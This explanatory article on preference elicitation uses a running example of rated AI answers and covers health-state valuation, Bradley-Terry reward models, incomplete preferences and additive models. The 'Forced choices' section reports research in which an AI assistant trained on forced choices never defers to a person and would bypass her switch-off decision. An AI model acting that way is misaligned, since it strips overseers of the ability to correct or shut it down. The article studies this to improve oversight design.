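# Eliciting human preferences over combinations of several attributes when not all combinations can be compared

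## Attributes, combinations and why some comparisons are missing

Preference elicitation means asking people which outcomes they prefer, usually to predict their preferences about outcomes they weren't asked about. Market researchers use it to estimate what buyers would pay for the features of a product, health economists use it to score how bad different illnesses are, and AI companies use it to train language models (programs that generate text) to give answers that people like. In all three fields, outcomes differ in several attributes at once, and the number of possible combinations grows so fast that people can judge only a small share of them. Researchers usually fill in the missing judgments with a statistical model. Another proposal is to rank only the combinations on which the judgments do not contradict one another, and to put all the rest at the bottom. Whether either method is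 sensible depends a good deal on why the judgments are missing.

### A running example

Suppose someone asks an AI model how to replace an electrical socket at home. The possible answers differ in four respects, or *attributes*, each of which can take one of three values, or *levels*.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Correctness | wrong, partly right, right |
| Caution | no warning, warning, refusal |
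| Detail | brief pointer, partial instructions, full instructions |
| Tone | cold, neutral, warm |

A *bundle* is a combination with one level for every attribute. For example, the bundle "right, warning, full instructions, warm" describes an answer that explains the whole job correctly, tells the user to switch off the power first, and does so kindly. An answer with the bundle "wrong, no warning, full instructions, warm" could get someone killed. Four attributes with three levels each make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 bundles.

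A *comparison* is a rater's judgment that one bundle is better than another or that the two are equally good. The 81 bundles form 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs. A *ranking* orders bundles from best to worst, with ties allowed, so a complete ranking gives a comparison for all 3,240 pairs.

At a minute each, comparing all the pairs would take one rater 54 hours. A rater who never contradicted herself could skip most of the work, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" imply "A is better than C". She could sort all 81 bundles with at most 440 comparisons by inserting them one at a time into a sorted list. That could still take more than seven hours, and people are not that consistent. A fifth attribute with three levels, such as length, would raise the count to 243 bundles and 29,403 pairs.

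Eighteen of the 81 bundles are peculiar. Nine combine a refusal with full instructions (three levels of correctness times three of tone). These are *impossible* because "refusal" here means that the model withholds the instructions, so an answer that gives every step is not a refusal. If "refusal" meant only that the answer contains a sentence declining to help, all nine could occur, because a model could write that sentence and then list every step anyway. The other nine combine a refusal with partial instructions. These are *implausible* because raters may find them odd, although an answer could decline to explain the job and still give the first two steps.

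Of the 3,240 pairs, 684 contain at least one impossible bundle. Another 603 contain at least one implausible bundle but no impossible one. The remaining 1,953 pairs contain only ordinary bundles.

### The same problem in health

The best-studied real case is the EQ-5D, a health questionnaire first developed in the late 1980s by the EuroQol Group, a network of researchers. Carpi, Gatti and De Vincenzo (2025), in *The EuroQol-5D questionnaires*, count more than 16,000 documents in the medical database PubMed that refer to it. The current version for adults, the EQ-5D-5L, came out in 2011. It has five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each attribute has five levels, which are no problems, slight problems, moderate problems, severe problems, and extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. A five-digit code describes each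 bundle, or *health state*, from 11111 (no problems on any attribute) to 55555 (the worst level on every attribute).

Five levels on five attributes give 3,125 health states and 4,881,250 pairs. A rater who spent a minute on each pair, working forty hours a week without holidays, would need 39 years to finish. Even a perfectly consistent rater would need more than 31,000 comparisons to sort the states. The older version of the questionnaire had three levels per attribute and 243 states. The EuroQol Group added two levels to make the questionnaire more sensitive, which multiplied the number of states by almost thirteen.

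Health economists nevertheless want a number for every state. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 adults across the United Kingdom about 102 of the 3,125 states. They used time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a state of ill health. If a participant judges ten years in some state and six years in full health to be equally good, the state gets a value of 0.6. Full health has a value of 1, being dead has a value of 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead have negative values. Each participant valued ten states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a plain-language summary of the study, and the worst state had a value of −0.567.

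Each of the 102 states received roughly 118 valuations on average, before the researchers removed the ones that participants said they would reconsider. The other 3,023 states, nearly 97% of the total, received none, so their values come from a statistical model fitted to the 102. Direct choices between states are even sparser. The EuroQol Group's standard design for studies of this kind includes 196 pairs, about one in every 25,000 possible pairs.

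The predicted values can affect which treatments patients receive. NICE, which advises on what the National Health Service should fund, multiplies years of life by the value of the health state in which patients spend them, and weighs the result against the cost. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values. In the consultation before the decision, NICE had set out a plan to require the new values in the standard analyses submitted to it, and to have data from the three-level questionnaire converted to match. Lamb, writing for the drug companies' trade association, which has an interest in the outcome, expects treatments that extend life to look generally more cost-effective, and treatments that improve life without extending it to look less so. Even if that forecast is wrong, a patient's access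 to a medicine can depend partly on the value of a health state that none of the 1,200 participants considered.

### How comparisons become numbers

Time trade-off produces a number directly. A comparison doesn't, since "A is better than B" leaves open by how much. To get from one to the other, researchers need a rule that connects scores with choices, and the usual rule is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every bundle a score. If A has the score *a* and B has the score *b*, then the probability that a rater prefers A is

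P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where e is the constant 2.718. Let A be "right, warning, full instructions, neutral" with a score of 2, and let B be the same answer but only partly right, with a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73. About 73 raters in 100 should prefer A.

In practice, researchers observe the choices and use the formula in reverse to estimate the scores. If 73 of 100 raters chose A over B, the difference in scores that makes this result most likely is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If 73 of 100 raters also prefer B to C, the wrong version of the same answer, then B scores about 1 above C and A about 2 above C. The formula then predicts that 88 of 100 raters would choose A over C, although nobody has compared the two. This is the simplest way to predict many comparisons from a few.

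A chain of comparisons has to connect all the bundles, because only differences between scores matter. Scores of 2 and 1 fit the data as well as 102 and 101. If raters compared refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers, one could add 10 to the score of every refusal and fit the data equally well, so the data could not show whether the model should refuse. The calculation also has no finite answer when raters are unanimous, unless the researchers add some restriction. If all 100 raters choose A over B, a larger difference between the two scores always fits better than a smaller one.

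A more serious limitation for this subject is that the formula allows only two responses, A or B. If 100 raters split evenly, the two answers get equal scores, meaning each has a probability of one half of being chosen. The scores are the same whether the raters found the answers equally good and picked at random, formed two groups of fifty who firmly disagreed, or could not decide and clicked on something to get to the next question.

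A list of 81 scores would be enough for the running example, but real answers are texts, and there are too many possible texts to list. AI developers therefore train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a text and returns a score. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developers then adjust the reward model, typically a neural network, until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible, commonly using the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent.

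The procedure assumes that everyone's choices reflect one true set of scores, apart from some noise. Conitzer and colleagues object that when raters really do differ, fitting a single model to all of them amounts to a vote whose rules nobody has chosen or can easily inspect. Another problem would remain even with a single rater, because a reward model scores any text, including kinds of answer that no rater has seen. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, whether their scores rest on human judgments or on extrapolation to kinds of answer that nobody judged.

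### Three reasons for a missing comparison

In a spreadsheet with one row for each of the 3,240 pairs, most rows would be empty after any realistic study. The empty rows would look the same whether nobody asked about the pair, the rater could not answer, or one of the two bundles cannot exist.

Almost any rater could quickly choose between "right, warning, full instructions, warm" and the same answer in a cold tone. If the row for this pair is empty, it was probably left out because the study had room for only 200 pairs. The UK study lacks direct valuations for 3,023 health states for the same reason. Researchers can ask raters about the missing pair or, if that costs too much, predict the answer from judgments about similar pairs. If raters prefer a warm tone to a cold one in other answers, they probably do here too, provided that the value of tone does not depend on the other attributes,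 as an additive model assumes. Researchers should not read the empty row as a sign of low quality, because the warm answer may be the best of all 81, and a rule that puts unranked bundles at the bottom would then place it last.

Other comparisons are missing because a rater was asked and could not decide. One example is the choice between "right, no warning, full instructions, neutral" and "right, refusal, brief pointer, neutral". The first answer is an accurate guide to the whole job that doesn't mention the power supply, and the second declines and tells the user to call an electrician. A rater may be unable to choose because the guide is better for a competent user but might kill a careless one. Moral stakes seem to make such indecision more common. Conitzer and colleagues cite work by McElfresh and colleagues (2021) on allocating donor kidneys, where people could become indecisive when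 their input had moral implications.

Asking this rater more questions of the same sort won't help, and a model that predicts her choice from her other judgments would assign her a preference she doesn't have. It is more useful to find out why she can't choose. If she is looking at real texts and knows too little about wiring to tell "right" from "partly right", an electrician can fill in the row. If she doesn't know who is asking, the researcher can tell her. If she knows everything she needs to and still finds neither answer better, nor the two equally good, then the bundles are *incomparable* for her, and the row should record that.

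A rater who can't compare two options needs a form that lets her say so. If the form has only two buttons, she will press one of them, and her answer will look like any other in the data. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that raters might choose among several formats, including partial rankings, which leave some answers unordered, and imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9". Richer formats take more work to process, but they keep hesitation from being recorded as a preference. They also matter for pairs that nobody has been asked about, because some of those would also prove unanswerable, and we can't know which until someone tries to compare them.

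The remedy for the 684 pairs that include an impossible bundle is to delete them before the study begins, because more questions or better forms would not make them comparable. No rater can compare "right, refusal, full instructions, warm" with anything, because no answer fits that description. A rater who faces such a pair has to reinterpret it, perhaps by imagining a polite refusal with all the steps underneath, and she then judges a different bundle from the one in the spreadsheet. Anyone who knows the definitions of the levels can delete these pairs without consulting raters, and the ranking can omit the nine impossible bundles or list them last.

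Deleting the 603 implausible pairs along with them would be a mistake. A model might well refuse to explain the job and still reveal the first two steps, and its developers would want to know whether people consider that better or worse than a plain refusal. Some raters will have no view, so an empty row here means either that nobody was asked about the pair or that the rater could not answer, and only the study's records can show which.

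## Incomparable, equally good, or never asked

A rater who considers two bundles and won't choose between them may find them equally good or incomparable. A form with a single "can't choose" button records both judgments the same way, but they have different consequences for the rest of the ranking. If the bundles are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other, which doesn't follow if they are incomparable.

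Decision theorists define the verdicts exactly using the relation "at least as good as". They ask two questions about each pair, and the two answers give one of four verdicts.

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A is better |
| no | yes | B is better |
| yes | yes | equally good |
| no | no | incomparable |

A pair that nobody asked about has no place in the table, because there are no answers to read.

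A rater has *complete* preferences if no pair of bundles falls in the last row. She has *transitive* preferences if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. *Indifference* means finding two bundles equally good. These definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006). Most economic theory assumes completeness, although people can often choose without it. Someone who must pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

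### The small-improvement test

In the socket example, one rater finds neither the accurate guide without a warning (A) nor the refusal (B) better. She prefers A+, a version of A with a warm tone instead of a neutral one, to A. If A and B were equally good, she would also have to prefer A+ to B. But a warmer tone has no bearing on whether the answer should have warned about the power supply, so she may well find that A+ is still not better than B. In that case, A and B are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incomparable.

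If she does prefer A+ to B, the test is inconclusive. A and B may have been equally good, or they may have been incomparable and the improvement big enough to make her prefer A+.

The test also relies on transitivity, which can fail when people can't perceive small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but she clearly prefers the first cup, with no sugar, to the last. Suppose she can notice a difference of 100 grains but nothing smaller. Cups with 500 and 450 grains then taste the same. A cup with 400 grains tastes better than the 500-grain cup but no better than the 450-grain cup, so the test would wrongly classify the 500-grain and 450-grain cups as incomparable. The result comes from her limited sense of taste, not from any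 conflict about coffee. An improvement of 200 grains, twice the smallest difference she can notice, would avoid the error, because a 300-grain cup tastes better than both. A researcher who uses the test on AI answers therefore needs an improvement that is easy to see but too small to outweigh whatever made the choice hard.

### Several utilities that must agree

A *utility function* gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. A single utility function can't represent incomparable bundles, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann proposed a theory of choice without completeness, which other economists later extended and clarified. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) describe a person in this theory as having a set of utility functions and finding one option at least as good as another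 only if every function in the set agrees.

Two functions are enough for the socket example, one measuring how helpful an answer is and the other how safe it is. Their values here are invented.

| Bundle | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A (guide without warning, neutral) | 6 | 1 |
| A+ (the same guide, warm) | 7 | 2 |
| B (refusal, neutral) | 3 | 8 |

A+ scores higher than A on both functions, so A+ is better. B scores lower than both A and A+ on helpfulness but higher on safety, so it is incomparable with both. The small-improvement test detects this pattern. Two bundles would be equally good only if they tied on both functions.

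The same numbers can also describe doubt about the facts. The first column is then the value of an answer if the user is competent, and the second is its value if the user is careless. If the probability of a careless user is *p*, A has an expected value of 6 − 5*p* and B has 3 + 5*p*, so A is better when *p* is below 0.3 and B when it is above. A rater who will say only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.5 can't rank them. She can't rank A+ and B either, because A+ is better only when *p* is below 0.4. The economist Truman Bewley developed a model of this kind, with one utility function and a set of probabilities. In it, one option is preferred to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in the set.

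What a researcher should do next depends on which model fits. Statistics about who asks such questions could narrow the range of *p*, but they wouldn't help a rater who can't weigh helpfulness against safety.

### Completing a partial ranking

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order, meaning a transitive set of comparisons without cycles, can be extended to a complete ranking that keeps all of those comparisons. For a finite list of bundles, we can build such a ranking by choosing two incomparable bundles, placing either one above the other, adding every comparison that follows by transitivity, and repeating until no incomparable pair is left. This never produces a cycle, because placing X above Y causes one only if Y already ranked above X, and then the two were not incomparable.

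The choice of top bundle is free at each step, so many complete rankings are usually possible. In the example, the rater has made only one comparison, preferring A+ to A. B can go above both, between them or below both, or it can tie with either, which makes five complete rankings. Each contains the comparison she made and two she didn't. Her comparison gives no more reason to put B last than to put it first.

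The number of complete rankings consistent with her judgments grows quickly. If she can rank ten helpful answers among themselves and ten refusals among themselves, but can't compare any helpful answer with any refusal, there are 184,756 such rankings, even excluding ties.

A common way to pick one ranking is to combine the utility functions with a weight. If safety gets the weight *w* and helpfulness gets 1 − *w*, the ranking is A+, A, B for any *w* below 0.3. It is A+, B, A between 0.3 and 0.4, and B, A+, A above 0.4. B ties with A at exactly 0.3 and with A+ at exactly 0.4. Each of the five rankings corresponds to some weight, so a researcher who reports one of them has chosen a weight for the rater. That may be reasonable, for example if a hospital or a company has to act and someone must decide how much safety counts. But the extra comparisons are then the decision-maker's judgments,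 and presenting them as the rater's would be misleading.

### Forced choices

A form that offers only "A" or "B" makes the rater choose even when she cannot compare the two. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that this makes a reasonable person look error-prone, and that an AI system trained on her choices may then have a reason to bypass her.

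One study uses a simplified situation in which an AI assistant helps one person and learns what she values from her choices. The assistant has a new plan, and it can carry it out, leave things as they are, or defer to her. If it defers, she either lets the plan go ahead or switches the assistant off. The assistant picks the option with the highest expected value for her.

Suppose first that she has a single utility function. If she never makes mistakes, deferring is at least as good as the other moves, since she will pick the better outcome. If she sometimes errs and the assistant is certain about what she values, deferring is never the best move, because it only adds the risk that she wrongly rejects the better plan. If she sometimes errs and the assistant is uncertain about her values, deferring can still be best, depending on how large the errors and the uncertainty are.

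Now give her two utility functions and a form with two buttons. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she combines the functions with a weight, but that the weight varies a little from one choice to the next, because she has no settled weight to apply. Suppose that her weight on safety averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks A over B whenever the weight falls below 0.3, which happens about 69 times in 100. Their general formula is

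P(A over B) ≈ Φ(m / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|)),

where d₁ and d₂ are A's leads over B on the two functions, m is the average of the two leads at her usual weights, τ is the standard deviation of the weight, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Here d₁ is 3, d₂ is −7 and m is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 7 = 0.5. The divisor is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and Φ(0.5) is 0.69. The more the two functions disagree about a pair, the larger the divisor and the more random her choices look. Between A+ and A they agree completely, and she never wavers.

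Her choices between A and B look like those of someone who slightly prefers A and presses the wrong button 31 times in 100. The Bradley-Terry formula would score A 0.8 higher than B. An assistant that treated this as settled would never defer to her, because it would wrongly count her choices of B as mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that two options are incomparable and having the AI learn several utility functions instead of one. The AI then treats one move as better than another only if it is better on the functions jointly. Under this rule, deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting alone, as is also true with a single function. In a simulation, their method recovered two hidden functions from 100 choices among 60 options well enough to reproduce the choices.

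The conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the person's weight varies randomly around a stable average, that the assistant's only goal is to serve her, and, most importantly, that the assistant has no uncertainty about her values. Benavoli and colleagues think this last assumption is realistic for ordinary neural networks, which typically return a single estimate. In 1,000 simulated cases with a single utility function and 30 noisy comparisons each, a learner that returned a single estimate never deferred, while learners that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. So part of the problem could go away if developers modelled uncertainty better, even if they kept the two-button form.

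A weight that doesn't vary at all creates a different and possibly worse problem. If a rater uses a weight of 0.25 for the whole session just to get through it, her answers will form a complete and transitive ranking, and no statistical test will detect that she had no view on how much safety should count.

The remedy has drawbacks too. Several functions are harder to estimate than one, and when neither of two actions is better on all of them, the assistant has no basis for choosing. The usual way of training language models also requires a single score for each answer, so someone would still have to weigh the functions against each other, though they would at least do it openly.

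### Experiments that let people decline

How much this matters depends on how often people find options incomparable. Economists have tried to measure this by letting participants avoid choosing, usually with real money or goods at stake.

The most direct solution is to let people answer "I don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 people online to compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Each participant answered 50 questions with four possible responses (the first gamble ranks higher, the second ranks higher, they rank exactly the same, or "I don't know") and the same 50 questions with only the first two. To encourage careful answers in the four-response version, the researchers used those answers to estimate each person's preferences. Any bonus from this part depended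 on what the estimate implied for a choice the person had never faced. The estimate excluded "I don't know" answers.

About 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have distinguished this answer from a tie. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Payoffs also lay further apart in pairs where people said "I don't know" than in pairs they ranked the same. This would be expected if incomparability comes from large trade-offs, and it suggests that bundles that differ on several attributes will be harder to compare than bundles that differ on one.

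Forcing a choice made people less consistent. In the two-response version, 4.0% of choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences in the four-response version. People also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when free to decline. The reversals clustered on the questions to which other participants had answered "I don't know", with correlations of at least 0.8. If every reversal counts as hidden incompleteness, 98% of participants had some. That figure surely overestimates real conflict because, as Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge, people's choices may vary at random.

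People can also put a choice off. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose from 26 sets of two to five headsets. One group had to choose every time. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", at a cost of £1 or 50p if that set later counted for payment and the participant won a headset. About 35% of the second group deferred at least once. Of those who could defer, 71% made choices without any reversals or cycles, compared with 57% of those who couldn't. For most of those who deferred, a model with incomplete preferences fitted their behaviour better than the standard model.

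Much of the 14-percentage-point gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After the researchers corrected for this, the gap shrank to about 4 points. Even the uncorrected difference was statistically significant only when they pooled their two experiments, with 282 participants in total, and a third experiment, with lotteries, found no significant overall difference. A personality questionnaire provides better evidence that indecision contributed to inconsistency. Among people who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the least decisive third. When people could defer, the indecisive were about as consistent as the decisive.

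A third way to avoid choosing is to let chance decide. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) had participants bet €15 on the colour of a ball from one of two urns. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other held a known mixture, which changed from all red to all black over 21 decisions, in steps of five balls. In each decision, participants could pick an urn or leave the choice to a fair random device. Someone with a definite estimate of her chances with the unknown urn should be indifferent at one mixture at most, but about half of the participants used the random device more than once. When the researchers replaced the unknown urn with a certain payment, hardly anyone used it more than once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

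But some people may just like to randomise. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a second experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that, of the people who randomised repeatedly, half would never pay a small amount to randomise and about a third always would. Cettolin and Riedl take the first group to have incomplete preferences and the second to want randomness for its own sake.

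*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) went further in ruling out explanations other than incomplete preferences. Its 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could randomise between the two bets. They also stated the chance of winning that would make a lottery as attractive as each bet, and could give a range. Participants randomised in 63% of rounds. In 32% of those rounds, their other answers showed that they considered the two bets equally good. In another 38%, the answers were consistent with complete preferences that favour hedging, since randomising evenly wins half the time whichever shape is larger. Neither explanation fitted the remaining 30%, which the researchers attribute to incomplete preferences.

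In one of their comparisons, adding an attribute made people less able to rank the options but barely changed how often they were right. People had to pick the larger of two squares or the larger of two rectangles with almost the same areas. The rectangles added an attribute because people had to judge two side lengths instead of one. With the rectangles, 28% of rounds were inconsistent with even a very flexible model of complete preferences, compared with 19% for the squares.

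True ties are also common, and a two-button form can't record them either. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose several goods at once from each of 50 sets. Most came close to maximising a single utility function, and their choices typically revealed more than three ties between different goods.

### Uncertainty and effort

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that anyone's preferences are incomplete. Perhaps the participants had a preference but didn't know it, or didn't make the effort to work it out.

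Some people who seem unable to compare two options probably lack information or have not yet worked out what they like. In the experiment by Halevy and colleagues, one shape really was larger and everyone wanted to bet on it, so measuring the shapes would have resolved the difficulty. In a further test, Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 new participants gambles with hidden amounts and payoffs such as 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1). The share who said "I don't know" at least once rose to 76%. Those people were mostly missing a number or unwilling to do algebra, and it would be odd to say that they had conflicting values. Among participants who had to choose a headset every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new set, apparently because some of them were working out what they liked.

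Lack of information can't fully explain why people say "I don't know", however. When Nielsen and Rigotti told other participants the exact odds of each gamble, 37% still said it at least once, almost the same share as before. These people knew everything relevant about the gambles but were unsure how much risk they wanted to take. More thought might have settled that, but it is less clear that they already had a definite preference to discover.

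The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three possibilities. A gap in someone's preferences may have exactly one resolution, which she would reach with more knowledge or reflection. It may have several, so which one she would reach is undetermined. Or it may have none, as when someone can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The sceptic is right only if nearly all gaps have exactly one resolution.

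Experiments on options with two criteria are evidence against the idea that people have a single complete ranking in their heads. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes work by Tversky and colleagues in which people either chose between two options directly or filled in a missing value that would make the two equally good. The two methods gave systematically different preferences. If people had a complete ranking, both methods should have given the same preferences, unless at least one of them distorts the answers. Distortion is quite possible, but if it occurs, a researcher who uses only one method can't know whether she has measured the ranking or the distortion.

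Researchers studying AI answers can find out why raters declined to choose by asking them again about a sample of those pairs, with the missing facts and more time, preferably on different days and in different formats. If most raters settle on the same answer each time, they originally said "can't choose" because of uncertainty or effort, and it is worth paying for better-informed raters. If their answers keep changing, or they still decline, the bundles are probably incomparable for them.

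## When attributes can be valued separately

When researchers don't have time to ask about every comparison, they usually assume that people value each attribute separately, so that a warm tone improves a detailed answer as much as it improves a brief one. This assumption lets them use a few dozen judgments to predict the results of thousands of comparisons. If it is false, the predictions can be badly wrong, even for a rater who never contradicts herself.

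### Preferential independence

An attribute is *preferentially independent* of the others if a rater ranks its levels in the same order whatever the rest of the bundle looks like. The definition extends to groups of attributes. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, split the attributes into a group X and a remainder Y. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for any combinations x₁ and x₂ within the group and any combinations y₁ and y₂ within the remainder,

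x₁y₁ is at least as good as x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ is at least as good as x₂y₂.

Tone in the socket example is probably independent of the other three attributes. Those attributes have 27 combinations of levels, and a rater who prefers warm to cold in one combination probably does so in all 27, so one judgment settles 27 pairs. If all four attributes are independent, she needs only 12 judgments, three per attribute, to rank the levels of each. Those 12 judgments settle every pair in which one bundle is at least as good on all attributes and better on at least one, which is 1,215 of the 3,240 pairs.

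The other 2,025 pairs involve a trade-off. If we know only that she prefers right to partly right and warm to cold, we can't predict whether she prefers a right answer in a cold tone to a partly right one in a warm tone. We also need to know how much each difference matters to her.

### Part-worths

An *additive model* supplies the amounts by giving every level a number, called its *part-worth*. The value of a bundle is the sum of its four part-worths. Here is an invented set for one rater.

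| Attribute | Part-worths |
|---|---|
| Correctness | wrong 0, partly right 4, right 9 |
| Caution | no warning 0, refusal 1, warning 3 |
| Detail | brief pointer 0, partial instructions 2, full instructions 3 |
| Tone | cold 0, neutral 1, warm 2 |

The bundle "right, warning, full instructions, cold" is worth 9 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 15, and "partly right, warning, full instructions, warm" is worth 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12, so she should prefer the first, despite its cold tone. The warning and the full instructions add the same 6 points to both bundles, so they don't affect the comparison.

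The table has 12 numbers, but only differences matter, so we can set one level of each attribute to zero and estimate the other eight. A model that gave each of the 81 bundles its own value would need 80 numbers, with one bundle set to zero. For the EQ-5D-5L, the additive model needs 20 numbers and the unrestricted one 3,124. Researchers can estimate part-worths from choices by using each bundle's sum of part-worths as its score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each choice then helps to estimate the part-worths of all the levels on which the two bundles differ, and so helps to value other bundles with those levels, including bundles that nobody has judged.

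### Which rankings an additive model can fit

*Conjoint measurement* is the theory of when suitable part-worths exist. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a central theorem in 1960, in a paper reprinted as *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013). The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed the theory by a different route in 1964.

Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, extends Debreu's theorem. Suppose at least three attributes matter to the rater and their levels form a continuum, as prices do. Then a continuous additive model exists exactly when her ranking is complete and transitive, has no sudden jumps, and satisfies *coordinate independence*. Coordinate independence means that if two bundles have the same level of one attribute, changing it to the same new level in both never changes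 which bundle is better.

Coordinate independence is a stronger condition than the independence of each attribute on its own. For example, a rater might always prefer full instructions to a brief pointer and a warm tone to a cold one. When the answer is right, she prefers full instructions in a cold tone to a brief pointer in a warm tone. When the answer is only partly right, she prefers the brief pointer in a warm tone, because she would have to check every step anyway. Each attribute is independent on its own, but changing both answers from right to partly right reverses her choice, and no part-worths can reproduce that reversal.

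With only two attributes, coordinate independence is no stronger than the simple test, and the theorem needs a further condition. Suppose that only detail and tone vary, and that a rater prefers

- partial instructions in a cold tone to a brief pointer in a neutral tone, and
- full instructions in a neutral tone to partial instructions in a warm tone.

If we write both preferences as inequalities between part-worths and add them up, "partial" and "neutral" appear on both sides and cancel, so full instructions in a cold tone must beat a brief pointer in a warm tone. No additive model fits the preferences of a rater who disagrees, even if her rankings of tones and of amounts of detail never change. The rule she violates is called *double cancellation*, and Wakker gives a version of it for ties, the *Thomsen condition*.

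Luce and Tukey's approach replaces continuity with two conditions. *Solvability* requires that if one level of an attribute makes a bundle better than another bundle and a different level makes it worse, some level makes the two equally good. The *Archimedean* condition requires that no difference is infinitely large compared with another, so a long enough series of equal small gains on one attribute outweighs any fixed loss on another. Wakker prefers this approach because it covers more cases.

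An attribute with three levels usually satisfies neither continuity nor solvability, since there may be no level between "warning" and "no warning" that produces a tie. For finite lists, the exact requirements form an endless series of ever longer cancellation rules, which Wakker says cannot be tested straightforwardly. A particular set of judgments is easier to check, because we can write each comparison as an inequality between sums of part-worths and have a computer search for numbers that satisfy all of them.

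An additive model also requires complete preferences, so a rater who finds some bundles incomparable would need several sets of part-worths, one for each of her utility functions.

### A coherent ranking that no additive model fits

Suppose a rater prefers full instructions to a brief pointer if the answer warns about the power supply, but prefers the brief pointer if it doesn't. Her preference is reasonable because full instructions without a warning could lead people to start work on a live socket. Her values for correct answers in a neutral tone might be as follows.

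| | Full instructions | Brief pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 | 6 |
| No warning | 1 | 4 |

Her ranking is complete and has no cycles. But the part-worth of full instructions would have to be higher than that of a brief pointer to fit her preference in the first row, and lower to fit her preference in the second.

We can still fit an additive model to her values. Least squares gives 8.25 and 7.75 in the first row and 2.75 and 2.25 in the second. The model correctly ranks the top bundle first, but it scores full instructions higher in both rows, so it wrongly ranks the dangerous guide above the brief pointer.

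An *interaction* occurs when the value of a level depends on another attribute. Many interactions are milder than the one in the table above. Suppose the four values were 6 and 3 with a warning and 2 and 1 without. Full instructions would add 3 points in one row and 1 in the other, so the values would not be additive. But full instructions would double the value in both rows, and taking logarithms turns doubling into adding a constant. The logarithms rank the bundles in the same order as the values, so an additive model can reproduce the ranking. No rescaling can make the values in that table additive, because rescaling never changes the order of the bundles.

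Whether the milder kind matters depends on what people do with the numbers. A developer who only wants to know which answer is better can rescale them freely. NICE multiplies the value of a health state by years of life, so it can't rescale freely because it needs the sizes of the differences to be right as well as the order.

### Values for overlapping groups of attributes

The obvious repair is to value caution and detail together and everything else separately. Peter Fishburn generalised this idea in the 1960s by allowing the groups to overlap, and computer scientists call his model *generalised additive independence*. If full instructions are also worth more in a right answer than in a wrong one, detail belongs in two groups:

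value = v₁(caution, detail) + v₂(detail, correctness) + v₃(tone).

This model has 16 free numbers, twice as many as the additive model but far fewer than 80.

Here is how it predicts the value of a bundle that nobody has judged. Suppose that, in a neutral tone and with full instructions, the rater gives these values:

- partly right with a warning, 5
- right without a warning, 1
- partly right without a warning, −4

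Caution and correctness are never in the same group, so for a fixed amount of detail, going from partly right to right adds the same value with or without a warning. Without a warning, the value rises from −4 to 1, a gain of 5. A partly right answer with a warning is worth 5, so a right answer with a warning should be worth 5 + 5 = 10. Fishburn showed that the value of any bundle follows from sums and differences like these.

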